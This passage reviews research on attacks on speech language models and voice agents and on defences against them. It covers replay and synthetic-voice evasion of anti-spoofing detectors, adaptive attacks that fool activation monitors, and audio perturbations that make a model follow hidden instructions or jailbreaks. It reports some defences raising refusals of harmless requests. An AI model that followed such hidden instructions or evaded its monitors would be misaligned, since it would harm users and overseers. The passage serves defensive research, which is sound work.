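A developer who has a synthetic speech detector still needs a separate replay detector. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) played human and synthetic speech through loudspeakers and re-recorded it, using 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. Their best detector, which combines a wav2vec front end with AASIST, accepted 97.7% of the replayed human speech as genuine, almost the same share as before playback. Playing a perturbed recording of a person through a loudspeaker would therefore not be enough to make such a detector flag it.

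Playback also made synthetic voices harder to detect. The detector caught every original clip from the voice cloner XTTS v2 but only 59% after playback, and its overall EER rose from 4.7% to 18.2%. Adding noise to the originals had little effect, so the loudspeaker and room had probably removed the traces of synthesis. Training with simulated room echoes lowered the EER to 11%. An attack in a synthetic voice may therefore be harder for an ordinary countermeasure to catch when played in a room than as a file, while the opposite is true for a replay detector.

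### Harmless loudspeakers

A replay detector cannot distinguish a hostile recording from the sound of a television. Ahmed and colleagues regard this as an advantage at home, where an assistant should ignore commands from the TV. But a voice agent may also need to understand speech from a loudspeaker, such as remote participants in a meeting or a voice message that a user asks about. Strict replay detection would also reject speech from people who talk with a speech-generating device.

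Replay detectors also wrongly reject some live speech. At a false rejection rate of 5%, a person who gives 20 commands a month would be refused about once a month. Ahmed and colleagues suggest asking the user for a spoken password when the detector rejects a command, which would make a false rejection less annoying.

Overlapping speech is also a problem for a detector that gives one verdict for the whole recording. In Void's test with two people chatting, the replayed command was clear enough for a speech recogniser to transcribe. In Liu and colleagues' attacks, the live user is the main speaker and the injected instruction lies underneath, so a single verdict would either let the instruction through or block the user's real request as well. Their defence separates the voices and checks whether they belong to the same speaker. It detected up to 96% of attacks but raised more false alarms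 in crowded settings. A replay detector could in principle examine each separated voice, though the separation might disturb the replay traces it relies on.

### What each delivery route leaves to measure

| How the attack arrives | Loudspeaker traces the attacker cannot avoid |
|---|---|
| Uploaded file, or a file the agent fetches | None |
| Network stream fed directly from a computer | None |
| Telephone call with audio fed into the line | None |
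| Telephone call with a loudspeaker held to the handset | Some, but the line removes many of them |
| Loudspeaker in the room with the agent's microphone | Yes |

Files and direct streams can still contain loudspeaker traces by accident. For example, a phone recording of a meeting may pick up remote participants through a speaker, and a network call may pick up a television in the room. These traces come from the original scene and are unrelated to any perturbation added later, so a detector that reacted to them would block harmless recordings without making attacks easier to catch.

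Loudspeaker playback is harder to detect over the telephone. The telephone band starts at about 300 Hz, which excludes the loudspeaker enclosure's resonance and most of the energy in pops. The service also receives only one channel, so it cannot compare microphones. Some of the change in the balance of frequencies may survive, but an attacker who finds that this exposes the attack can feed the audio directly into the line instead.

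Only attacks that must be played through the air are certain to leave measurable traces, and those traces may not reach the agent's developer. Meng and colleagues used development boards because commercial smart speakers do not give users access to the original recordings. Xu and colleagues describe voice-controlled systems that filter speech to roughly the telephone band before analysing it. Replay detection therefore works best on the device, before the microphone signals are filtered or mixed, and a company that receives only a processed stream would depend on the device's manufacturer to run the detector.

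## What happens when the attacker knows the detector is there?

Most tests in the earlier sections ran detectors on attacks designed for other targets. A persistent attacker will eventually notice that something is screening the audio and change the attack. Security researchers therefore judge a defence by the best attack that someone who knows how it works can make, which they call an adaptive attack. The rule comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design.

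Results against fixed attacks can greatly overstate how well a defence works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) retested 12 published defences of text language models against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

*TriShieldRAG* (2026) recounts a similar history in older machine-learning research. Ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs each failed once attackers optimised against the quantity the method measured. Tailored attacks also broke seven of nine defences accepted at a single conference, and later thirteen more. The ten detection methods are the closest precedent for using a countermeasure as a screen, because they were designed solely to detect adversarial inputs.

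### A second model to fool

An attacker needs a recording that makes the speech language model respond in a chosen way. If a detector screens the audio, the recording must also score as bona fide. Fewer recordings meet both conditions, so finding one can be harder. It is rarely impossible, because even a short recording can be altered in many ways that have the same effect on a model.

How hard it is to attack the model without being detected depends on what the detector measures. If it measures something the attack needs, the attacker has to weaken the attack somewhat to avoid detection. Otherwise, the attacker may be able to avoid detection without weakening the attack at all.

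Among jailbreak detectors for text models, some have failed against adaptive attacks and others have stopped most of them. HiddenDetect looks for signs of a jailbreak in a language model's internal activations. According to *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), adaptive attacks got harmful answers past it 78% of the time on one model and 90% on another, while its detection rate fell to almost zero. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports much better results for a monitor called RTV. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times the computation. According to the paper, this is because a jailbreak has to suppress the model's tendency to refuse, and RTV looks for that suppression. However, RTV's designers ran this test themselves, and an outsider might find a better attack.

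An anti-spoofing detector is in a weaker position than RTV because it measures signs of a voice's origin, which an attack on a language model doesn't generally need to change. In the Malafide audio experiments, evading the detector did conflict with the attack's other goal, but only because a speaker verifier also had to recognise the victim's voice. A general-purpose voice agent accepts any voice, and a user who reads a jailbreak prompt aloud is already producing the genuine human speech that the detector is meant to accept.

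### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access can calculate how each small change to a recording would affect the detector's score. Nasr and colleagues distinguish black-box systems that return scores from those that return only a final answer, which gives the attacker much less information. A voice agent may reveal even less. If a call ends abruptly, the caller cannot easily tell whether the countermeasure, a text filter or the language model ended it.

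An attacker can also build the attack against a different detector and hope that it transfers to the hidden one. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of test, in which the attacker never queries the target. Success depends on how much the two detectors have in common. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes a black-box attack that used a substitute detector and worked more than 90% of the time against RawNet2 and AASIST, but notes that the attack may do worse if the target's architecture is very different.

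Many good countermeasures are public, which blurs these distinctions. Baroudi and colleagues tested the released version of AASIST because it is what a practitioner would use. If an operator installs that version unchanged, an attacker can download a copy and have white-box access to the detector, even though the service itself reveals nothing.

### Detectors under direct attack

*Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (Uddin, Farooq and Malik, 2025) is the broadest test so far. It covers five datasets and twelve detectors, six of which take the raw waveform as input and six a spectrogram. The optimised attacks assume white-box access. The paper also tests ordinary processing, such as added noise or a change of pitch, which needs no knowledge of the detector. The table shows average EERs.

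| Detectors | No attack | Ordinary processing | Strongest optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 30% | 42–47% | 87% |
| Spectrogram | 19% | 44–53% | 62% |

An EER above 50% means the detector tends to score fakes as more genuine than real speech. Even the most robust waveform detector had an EER of 68% under the strongest attack.

These detectors were weak to begin with, so the benchmark provides little evidence about the best ones. The spectrogram results also contain errors. For ASVspoof 5, every detector has exactly the same figures under all four optimised attacks. Elsewhere the paper reports an EER of 22% with an AUROC of 0.57, but that EER implies an AUROC of at least 0.61. The collapse of the waveform detectors is more believable, and better-controlled work supports it.

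In *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters*, Alavi (2026) started from a much stronger detector, an XLSR front end joined to an AASIST classifier. The attacker had white-box access and built a new Malafide filter for each version of the detector. Alavi compared several ways of hardening the detector during training. The EERs below are averages over five training runs.

| Training | ASVspoof 2019, clean | ASVspoof 2019, attacked | In-the-Wild, clean | In-the-Wild, attacked |
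|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5% | 14.0% | 11.0% | 37.2% |
| With random filters | 1.6% | 8.7% | 13.2% | 36.7% |
| With filters optimised to fool it | 1.5% | 5.1% | 13.1% | 27.8% |
| With optimised additive noise | 1.4% | 6.4% | 11.5% | 44.9% |

Training on random filters, the usual way to prepare a detector for unfamiliar channels, barely helped the detector on the In-the-Wild dataset under attack. Training on optimised filters did help, and a preregistered comparison over ten runs confirmed that it worked better than training on random ones. Every hardened version made more errors on clean speech than the standard detector. Training on optimised noise also seems to have made the detector more vulnerable to filters on In-the-Wild. This is a bad sign for hardening in general, because an adaptive attacker can choose a kind of change the developer did not prepare for.

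Part of the benefit may also come from simply choosing better when to stop training. In a smaller follow-up on ASVspoof 5 data, Alavi used speech from unfamiliar synthesisers to make that choice. The standard detector's EER under attack was then 18.3%, about the same as the hardened detector's 19.5%, and its error on clean speech was only half as high.

*Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) reports a similar partial success. When the attacker knew how the detector had been hardened, its EER rose from 0.5% to 7.9%, while a baseline detector's rose from 1.2% to 22.1%. In both studies, hardening reduced the damage from a known type of attack but did not eliminate it.

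Commercial detectors have weaknesses of this kind too. In *Proteus*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026) describe how their company, Resemble AI, continually tests its production detector. They found that certain sequences of everyday processing, such as compression and echo, reliably reverse the detector's classification while the speech stays intelligible. The company retrains the detector using these failures. Such testing is worth copying, though it finds only the weaknesses that the search covers.

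### Attacks built on a different detector

An attack transferred to another detector is much less predictable than a direct attack. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (Farooq, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack that was built using known detectors and then run on others. On ASVspoof 2019, the accuracy of one detector that had guided the attack fell from 98% to 26%. Accuracy fell from 92% to 54% on a detector the attacker knew only in outline, a smaller version of another that had guided the attack.

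The paper is inconsistent about which detectors guided the attack. RawNet2 is the only black-box target never listed as one of them, so its results are the safest measure of transfer. RawNet2's accuracy fell from 96% to 92% on ASVspoof 2019, but from 88% to 64% on In-the-Wild. A detector that seems to resist transferred attacks on familiar recordings may be much more vulnerable on the varied audio that a voice agent receives.

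*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Deepfake Audio Detectors and Vocoder Fingerprint Detectors* (2026) shows that attacks can transfer unevenly between detectors. The researchers optimised every attack against AASIST, then tried it on three detectors that identify which vocoder produced a recording. One attack fooled AASIST on 26% to 53% of clips, depending on the vocoder. It fooled one of the other detectors almost every time and had no measurable effect on another. Another attack never fooled AASIST but fooled one of the other detectors on every clip. It also badly degraded the sound, and naming any wrong vocoder counted as a failure by the detector, so the damage alone may explain much of the attack's success. All the speech imitated a single speaker.

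Better attack methods can make transfer more reliable. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026) reports an average black-box success rate of 89% against detectors of synthetic singing, across 24 combinations of detector and pretrained speech model. An older method had a 13% success rate on one of those combinations, so a developer who tested with only that method would have thought the detector was fairly safe.

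Attackers may not need perturbations. In *FoeGlass* (2026), synthetic speech selected because it fooled one detector also fooled others. In almost all cases, it fooled them more often than speech from an uninformed baseline did, so detectors apparently share some weaknesses.

The most systematic evidence comes from images. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 image detectors and tested attacks built on each one against all the others. Average success was 7% for one attack method and 20% for the other. The rate was 64% when an image counted as a success if an attack built on any eligible substitute detector worked, using either method. No eligible substitute shared the target's architecture or its full training set. An attacker would not know in advance which substitute to use for which image, so 64% is an upper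 limit for that pool of detectors, but an attacker who can try many versions could get closer to it than the averages suggest.

Attacks transferred better between detectors with the same architecture, pretraining or training data. If the same is true for audio, adapting a public detector gives operators little secrecy, because so many speech detectors share a wav2vec 2.0 front end, an AASIST classifier or ASVspoof training data.

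### An audit of two public detectors

*Watching the Wrong Thing* (Gavin_Lee, 2026) describes in unusual detail what an attack does inside a countermeasure. It is one person's project report, which grew out of a short course on AI safety. It compares AASIST, which has about 300,000 parameters, with SSL-AASIST, whose pretrained front end brings the total to about 318 million. The two have nearly the same design after the front end.

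A white-box attack reversed AASIST's verdict on 91.9% of the clips it targeted. Random noise with exactly the same energy did so on 0.09%, or about one clip in 1,100. The optimised direction of the change therefore accounts for nearly all of the effect. (Elsewhere the report gives AASIST a rate of 9.7% under random noise, without explaining the difference.)

The original plan was to catch such attacks with a monitor, a second detector that analyzes the countermeasure's internal activations. The monitor learns the normal pattern of those activations and flags recordings that depart from it. Gavin_Lee tested it at several points inside each network. At the best point in AASIST, its AUROC was 0.987 for distinguishing attacks from clean speech.

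That figure fell to 0.851 when the harmless recordings were also processed, most with added noise of the same energy as the attack and the rest with MP3 compression or resampling. With a threshold chosen on clean speech, the monitor would have flagged 73% of these harmless recordings. With a threshold that limited false rejections to 5%, it caught about 61% of attacks when the harmless audio was compressed or resampled, and 55% when the harmless audio had added noise.

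The choice of harmless recordings also changed which monitor looked better, so a developer who compared the two on clean speech alone would have picked the wrong one. SSL-AASIST's monitor had an AUROC of only 0.823 against clean speech but 0.920 against processed speech.

Both detectors failed on new data even without an attacker. They were trained on ASVspoof 2019, and on ASVspoof 5 AASIST had an EER of 29.6% and SSL-AASIST had one of 4.2%. At their original thresholds, AASIST rejected 70% of genuine speech and SSL-AASIST rejected 58%. Moving the threshold eliminated most of SSL-AASIST's errors but less than a quarter of AASIST's. AASIST's internal features no longer separated genuine from spoofed speech well. SSL-AASIST may have had an advantage, since its front end was pretrained on a collection that overlaps with the genuine speech in ASVspoof 5.

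AASIST's average confidence on the genuine clips it rejected was 93%, so an operator who sent only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would have caught few of these mistakes.

Another experiment tested the reverse attack, making genuine speech look spoofed. On ASVspoof 5 recordings, this worked almost every time against both detectors. Adding a detector to a voice agent could therefore create a new risk, because someone who can tamper with a recording might get it blocked.

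These attacks all targeted the countermeasures themselves and assumed white-box access. The recordings all came from ASVspoof databases, with no real telephone calls or noisy rooms. Of nine findings about how AASIST works, only three held in the same form for SSL-AASIST, so the results may not apply to a third detector.

### Is a defeated monitor worth keeping?

One attack in the audit was designed to fool AASIST and the monitor together. It lowered the monitor's AUROC to 0.088, meaning the monitor scored an attack as less suspicious than a harmless recording about 91% of the time. But the attack's success rate against AASIST also fell, from 92.2% to 13.0%. Gavin_Lee concludes that a monitor may be worth keeping even if it catches nothing, as long as evading it makes the attack much harder.

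In principle, deterring an attack is as good as detecting it, because an operator cares about how many attacks succeed. RTV's results on text models suggest that a monitor can meaningfully lower attackers' success rate. This is especially useful when attackers get few attempts. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, an attacker would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, and a 94% chance in twenty. Limiting failed attempts, as banks already do, would then make the monitor much more useful.

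An attacker who hides an instruction in a recording may have only one chance, since the user might play it only once. If evading the detector required a louder perturbation, the user would be more likely to hear it.

But the 13.0% figure is weak support for relying on this, because it comes from one attack on one monitor. An AUROC of 0.088 is far lower than an attacker needs to evade a monitor that already misses 39% of ordinary attacks, so the attack may have given up more success than necessary, and the best adaptive attack could do considerably better than 13%. In SSL-AASIST, the best place for the monitor was the part of the network that drives the verdict, and the audit could not repeat the experiment there.

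The monitor also had the advantage of reading the activations of the model under attack, so any attack on that model had to pass through what the monitor measured. A countermeasure in front of a voice agent would lack this advantage because it is a separate network whose features the speech language model does not use. Steering the model could therefore conflict much less with fooling the countermeasure.

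Limits on attempts help less when the detector is public, because an attacker with a copy can test recordings privately and send only those that pass. If the target speech language model is also open, the attacker can test recordings against it too. The service then receives a few successful attempts instead of many failures. Even a secret detector with strict limits may not be safe. *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2023) reports an attack that bypassed voice authentication systems up to 99% of the time within six attempts, without access to the systems' internals.

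The need for computing power is an even weaker barrier. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence does not provide real security if a cluster of GPUs can overcome it in a day. Both Alavi and the 2026 vocoder study also used perturbations that work on many recordings, so an attacker could reuse the result of one successful search in many attacks.

A monitor also blocks some harmless recordings, whether or not it ever stops an attacker. These mistakes may be acceptable for an agent that can move money, where a blocked caller can confirm a payment another way. They would be harder to justify for a general assistant.

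To show that a detector makes a voice agent harder to attack, a developer would have to measure how often an adaptive attack both steers the speech language model and passes the detector, at a false rejection rate that users would tolerate. The developer would then compare that with the same attack's success rate without the detector. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, so it is unknown how much harder a standard anti-spoofing detector makes the attack.

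## Do defences made for adversarial audio work better?

Unlike anti-spoofing detectors, defences designed for adversarial audio are based on how the audio affects the target model. Some try to detect that effect, while others change the audio or the model to prevent it.

### Distorting the recording and comparing the results

The oldest defence relies on adversarial audio being much more fragile than ordinary speech. An attacker tunes the perturbation to one recording and one model, so another small change to the sound may spoil it, whereas people can follow ordinary speech even over a poor phone line. A defender can therefore distort an incoming recording slightly, run the model on both versions and see whether the output changes.

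Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, built a detector for speech recognisers on this principle. It flags a recording x if

CER(C(x), C(g(x))) > t

where g is the distortion, C(x) is the recogniser's transcript of x, and t is a threshold. CER, the character error rate, is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. Suppose a harmless recording comes out as "play some music" both times. The CER is then 0. If an attack makes the recogniser produce "open the door", but the distorted version comes out as "play some music", most of the characters differ and the detector raises an alarm.

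WaveGuard's distortions include rounding the sample values, lowering the sampling rate and filtering. Two others rebuild the sound from a compact description based on how people hear speech. Hussain and colleagues found that most distortions reliably exposed four published attacks on speech recognisers. They also tested an attacker who knew exactly how the defence worked, and the two rebuilding methods withstood this attacker better than simple filtering or compression did.

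An earlier detector, from Yang, Li and colleagues' *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018), transcribes the first part of a recording by itself and compares the result with the same part of the full transcript. The two should agree for ordinary speech, but they may differ for adversarial audio because the perturbation was optimised to turn the whole recording into a chosen sentence. The detector had an AUROC of about 0.93 on attacks against the recogniser DeepSpeech.

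Yang and colleagues also reported that the detector resisted the adaptive attacks they tried. But according to Hussain and colleagues, other researchers later designed an attack that fooled it every time, and judged the original adaptive tests incomplete.

A system can also try to remove the attack by giving the model only a distorted version of the audio. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, simple distortions cut an attack's success rate from 84% to between 2% and 3%. But an attacker who allowed for the distortions could get past them, and lowering the sampling rate nearly quadrupled the recogniser's errors on harmless audiobook speech.

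### The same checks on speech language models

WaveGuard and the consistency check both need a transcript, which a speech language model may never produce. The model's answers are also open-ended, so two summaries of the same meeting may be worded differently even if nobody has tampered with the recording. A difference between two answers is therefore weaker evidence of an attack than a difference between two transcripts.

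Chen and colleagues tested several defences against their own attack, which uses white-box access to alter recordings inconspicuously so that speech language models follow hidden instructions whatever the user asks. The attack's average success rates across 13 models ranged from 79% to 96%.

Chen and colleagues adapted WaveGuard by comparing the model's next-word probabilities before and after each distortion. They measured the difference with a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart. The AUROC was below 0.6 for all four distortions, little better than guessing. They think the distortions failed to remove the perturbation and that the probabilities were too unstable to be a good signal. The second explanation concerns their replacement for WaveGuard's transcript comparison, so the test doesn't entirely refute WaveGuard's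 original principle.

Hiding some of the audio tokens from the model worked better, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.85 depending on how many were hidden. The EER was still 21% to 36%, high enough to limit its use where security matters. Chen and colleagues found that the model was so confident in its response to adversarial audio that hiding tokens had less effect. This is a problem for the whole approach, which depends on an attack's output being fragile.

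Asking the model to spot attacks did little good. Chen and colleagues added examples of injected instructions to the prompt, which lowered the attack success rate by less than seven percentage points for four of the six kinds of misbehaviour. Feng and colleagues also tested this kind of defensive prompting on jailbreaks.

In another defence, called self-reflection, the model compared its answer with the user's original request. This caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless cases. It caught openly malicious responses more often, but almost never caught attacks that made the model refuse an ordinary request. A refusal can look like normal behaviour even when it is what the attacker wanted.

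### Looking at the model's attention

Chen and colleagues got much better results from the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each part of the input affects each word of the answer. They subtracted the weights on the user's request from those on the recording, then trained a simple classifier on the differences. The classifier caught 93% of attacks (recall 0.93), and 98% of its alarms were correct (precision 0.98).

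Against an attacker who knew about the detector, recall fell to 0.69 and precision to 0.90. Evading the detector lowered the attack's success rate by at most ten percentage points. This loss was modest even though the detector measures something that the attack uses, which should make it hard to evade without weakening the attack.

If the number of attacks in the test stayed the same, the lower precision implies that false alarms roughly quadrupled. An unchanged detector would not have raised more false alarms on the same harmless recordings, so Chen and colleagues probably retrained it on the new attack. An operator who hadn't yet seen that attack might get worse results.

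Precision would also be much lower in a service where attacks are rare. Assuming half of the test recordings were attacks, the detector wrongly rejected about 2% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a service with one attack per thousand recordings would have about twenty false alarms for every attack caught. The detector's results come from the same attack it was trained to detect, so they don't show how well it would recognise a different one.

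### Changing the sound before it reaches the model

A defence can make an attack fail without recognising it. The simplest way is to add random noise to every recording, in the hope of drowning out the perturbation but not the speech. In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) tried this on four models they built from the language models Flan-T5 and Mistral. They used recordings of 15 people reading harmful questions, not synthetic voices.

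Without the noise, white-box attacks succeeded on 90% to 94% of the recordings. Noise 60 decibels below the speech, with a millionth of its energy, reduced this to between 3% and 8%. Noise 30 decibels below the speech reduced it to at most 2.2%.

The noise also made the models less helpful. On 100 harmless questions, the best model's share of helpful answers fell from 81% to 73% with the faintest noise and to 69% at 30 decibels. In a test this small, a difference of a few points could be due to chance, but all three models tested became less helpful at both noise levels. Peri and colleagues consider this loss acceptable and suggest that training with noisy speech could reduce it.

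Peri and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the noise. This attack succeeded 68% of the time against one of the models, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary attack at the same noise level. The perturbation had to be far louder, at 10 decibels below the speech instead of 60. That is a serious obstacle to hiding an instruction in another person's recording, but not to a jailbreak. They also limited the attacker's computing power and say that more could raise the success rate.

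*ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) defends a model by adding the same perturbation to the mel spectrogram of every incoming recording. The perturbation is optimised to make the model more likely to refuse harmful requests. To protect ordinary use, *ALMGuard* usually restricts it to the 48 of the spectrogram's 128 frequency bands that strongly affect refusals but have little effect on speech recognition.

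ALMGuard was tested on Qwen2-Audio, LLaMA-Omni, Lyra-Base and Qwen2.5-Omni. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the four models. It also includes two other defences for comparison, added noise and a prompt containing examples of refusals.

| Attack | Used to build ALMGuard? | No defence | Added noise | Prompt with refusals | ALMGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvWave, optimised audio | Yes | 53.5% | 15.0% | 22.3% | 4.6% |
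| AdvWave-P, optimised audio | Yes | 68.5% | 22.4% | 27.7% | 7.8% |
| Another optimised audio attack | No | 29.3% | 15.4% | 20.2% | 1.9% |
| Automatically reworded requests | Yes | 39.1% | 35.5% | 24.7% | 26.3% |
| Misleading examples in the prompt | No | 18.3% | 21.2% | 2.3% | 10.9% |
| Persuasive wording | No | 41.2% | 42.9% | 32.4% | 36.0% |

ALMGuard worked very well against optimised audio, including an attack its designers had not used to build it. It helped much less against attacks that relied on their wording. Noise did almost nothing against those attacks, as expected if the model can still understand the words.

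The effect of noise varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Noise reduced AdvWave's success rate on Qwen2-Audio from 86.4% to 3.7%, almost as low as ALMGuard's 3.1%. On LLaMA-Omni, noise reduced the rate only from 78.1% to 54.8%, while ALMGuard reduced it to 2.9%. A perturbation's brittleness therefore depends on the attack and the target model, and a developer can't assume that a little noise will disrupt every perturbation.

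ALMGuard's effect on ordinary use also varied by model. Qwen2-Audio's word error rate rose from 6.9% to 8.7%, compared with 12.1% under added noise. Its answer quality fell from 6.25 to 5.69 on a ten-point scale. Lyra-Base improved slightly on both measures. Qwen2.5-Omni's answer quality fell from 7.26 to 6.02 because Jin and colleagues had to use all 128 bands to make the defence work against reworded requests.

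ALMGuard was much less effective in the adaptive test. On LLaMA-Omni, an AdvWave attacker who knew ALMGuard's protective pattern did only 11.9% worse than against the undefended model. The attack still succeeded about two-thirds of the time, compared with 2.9% when the attacker hadn't allowed for ALMGuard. Against the other defences, the adaptive attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. Some traditional distortions, such as smoothing the waveform, even helped the attacker, perhaps because preparing for them made the attack more robust.

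ALMGuard also did poorly in a later comparison on Qwen2-Audio. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) retrained it and tested it on three sets of jailbreaks. With ALMGuard, the share of unsafe answers rose slightly on two sets and from 16.7% to 22.7% on the third. The sets include disguised wording, several languages and conversations between multiple speakers, so the result fits ALMGuard's weakness against attacks in the wording. However, Liao and colleagues were testing it as a rival to their own defence, and its designers might have tuned it better.

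Liao and colleagues also tried replacing the audio with a transcript. This cut unsafe answers from 42.5% to 3.2% on the multi-speaker conversations but raised them from 16.7% to 31.1% on another set. Transcription removes anything an attacker has hidden in the sound, but it may also make a spoken jailbreak clearer to a model that would have understood the audio poorly.

### Repairing or retraining the model

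Other defences change how the model processes the recording, rather than the recording itself. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly et al., 2025) tested activation patching, mainly on Qwen2-Audio. This method runs the model on the incoming recording and on a cleaned version, then overwrites the activations of the most noise-sensitive neurons with their values from the clean run. The paper's white-box attack succeeded about 80% of the time without a defence, but with patching the model avoided harmful answers to up to 99% of the attacks.

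An operator may not be able to reproduce the 99% safety result, because the clean values in that test came from the original recordings, which a service under attack would not have. The tests of everyday tasks took the clean values from the incoming audio after noise removal, so their good results come from a different set-up. Noise removal alone stopped 99.2% of the attacks, so patching with values from denoised audio may also work well, but the 99% result does not establish this.

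Patching's clearest advantage is that it harms ordinary answers less than noise removal does. On a ten-point scale, answer quality was 6.77 without a defence, 6.28 with noise removal and 6.80 with 5% of the language model's activations patched. The word error rate on clear audiobook speech was 2.6% without a defence, 3.4% with noise removal and 3.2% with patching. Patching triples the amount of inference, which could be a problem for a voice agent that has to answer quickly.

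Djanibekov and colleagues gave attackers white-box access to the undefended model, and argue that their test therefore covers strong attackers. But the attackers did not optimise against the patching, and the noise results show how much that can matter. The automatic safety test may also have counted nonsensical answers as successful defences, because it checked for affirmative or harmful phrases.

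Adversarial training, by contrast, permanently changes the model by training it on attacks. In *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats* (2025), Alexos, Peri and colleagues alternated between training the model to refuse harmful requests that carried freshly optimised perturbations and training it to answer harmless questions. The second kind of training was meant to keep the model helpful. They used four hours of harmful speech and up to 150 hours of harmless speech.

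They then ran white-box attacks on the trained models. This is a fair adaptive test because the attacker can use the model's parameters, which contain the defence. Under the strongest attack, the larger model gave safe answers 71.2% of the time, compared with 48.5% after ordinary safety training and 12.1% with no safety training. The best version of the smaller model reached only 33.3%, up from 7.6% after ordinary safety training.

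The test used only 66 recordings, all synthetic, and the larger model's safe answers rose from 32 to 47. The language model that judged the answers missed about a third of those that people had labelled unsafe, so the true safety rates are probably lower for every version. Alexos and colleagues also used the same general kind of attack in training and testing, and did not measure how often the trained models refused harmless requests. Still, this is one of the few defences that still helped in a test where the attacker could see the whole system.

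### Using the model's own recognition of harm

Liao and colleagues studied why jailbroken models fail to refuse. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six speech language models. The classifiers could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones when a jailbreak had succeeded, but the models showed almost no tendency to begin a refusal.

AEGIS, their defence, is designed to restore that connection. A small network uses the activations in a middle layer to give each request a risk score. AEGIS switches on extra components in the later layers only if the score is above a threshold. These components steer the model towards refusing, and AEGIS increases their strength until the answer meets a set criterion for a refusal.

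AEGIS reduced unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4% on average across six models and three sets of jailbreaks. The training data included other examples from the same sets, so the risk detector might have learned incidental features of them. When Liao and colleagues left each set out of training in turn, the average was 2.6%, still a large improvement. Voxtral Small did worse, with 10.3% and 13.2% of its answers unsafe on two of the held-out sets.

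AEGIS also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, which contains harmless requests that a cautious model may mistake for dangerous ones, refusals rose by 6.3 percentage points on average. For Voxtral Small, they more than tripled, from 3.2% to 10.9%. The increase might be smaller for ordinary requests, since XSTest is designed to detect excessive caution. Without the risk score, refusals would rise much more. On Qwen2-Audio, keeping the safety components on all the time raised them by 21.9 points, compared with 5.3 points for AEGIS under the same training arrangement.

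Liao and colleagues did not test AEGIS against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker would have to elicit a harmful answer while keeping the risk score low, which could be hard if the model needs to represent the harmful request to answer it. This argument needs testing, because the attention detector also measured something useful to the attack, and its designers could still evade it without weakening the attack much.

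### Compared with anti-spoofing detectors

The next table compares the main defences with a countermeasure.

| Defence | What it measures or changes | Access to the model's internals | Tests on unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countermeasure | Measures signs of synthesis, conversion or replay | None | Many unfamiliar voice generators, but apparently no optimised attacks on speech language models |
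| WaveGuard | Measures how much the output changes after distortion | Transcripts only, or next-word probabilities in the adapted version | Did poorly on Chen and colleagues' attack |
| Attention detector | Measures how the model divides its attention between recording and request | Needed for every recording | An adaptive version of the same attack |
| Added noise | Covers up the perturbation | None | Several attacks, with very different results on different models |
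| Activation patching | Replaces noise-sensitive activations | Needed for every recording | One general kind of optimised attack |
| ALMGuard | Adds a pattern that encourages refusals | Needed to design the pattern, which then goes into the spectrogram | Strong on one optimised attack, weaker on wording |
| Adversarial training | Teaches the model to refuse perturbed requests | Needed for training | New requests and stronger attacks of the same kind |
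| AEGIS | Detects a harmful request and strengthens refusal | Needed for every recording | Three sets of jailbreaks, each left out of training in turn |

Defences made for adversarial audio suit this task better than anti-spoofing detectors because they deal with the attack's effect on the model, whether the voice is human or synthetic. AEGIS can even respond to a harmful request that a person reads aloud.

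Peri, Djanibekov, Jin, Alexos, Liao and their colleagues all measured protection against jailbreaks, so their results may not apply to hidden instructions. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may still obey a hidden instruction to forward a message, and AEGIS may not give such an instruction a high risk score. Noise and activation patching might disrupt both kinds of attack, but their published success rates do not show this. Chen and colleagues tested defences against hidden instructions directly, and only the attention detector did well.

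Some defences also require access to the model. Companies that train or host a speech language model can retrain it or inspect its activations. A developer who rents a closed model through an online interface usually can't, so the provider would have to install those defences. The developer could still add noise to recordings or run a separate countermeasure. Noise is more promising against optimised perturbations because it has worked against some of them, but the developer would need to measure its effect on the particular model and on ordinary users' speech.

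We can't say exactly how much better these defences are, because nobody appears to have tested them and a standard countermeasure on the same recordings. Their papers also measure different things. A 2.6% rate of unsafe answers, for example, doesn't directly measure the share of attacks that a detector would reject.

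## What could several layers of defence achieve for a voice agent?

None of the defences in the previous sections deals well with both a jailbreak that a person reads aloud and an instruction hidden in someone else's recording. A company could combine several of them, so that an attack has to get past every one to do damage. Luo and colleagues recommend this approach, known as defence in depth, because research on attacking speech language models is far ahead of research on protecting them. Extra layers help more if they miss different attacks and turn away few harmless callers.

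### One call, from the phone line to a refund

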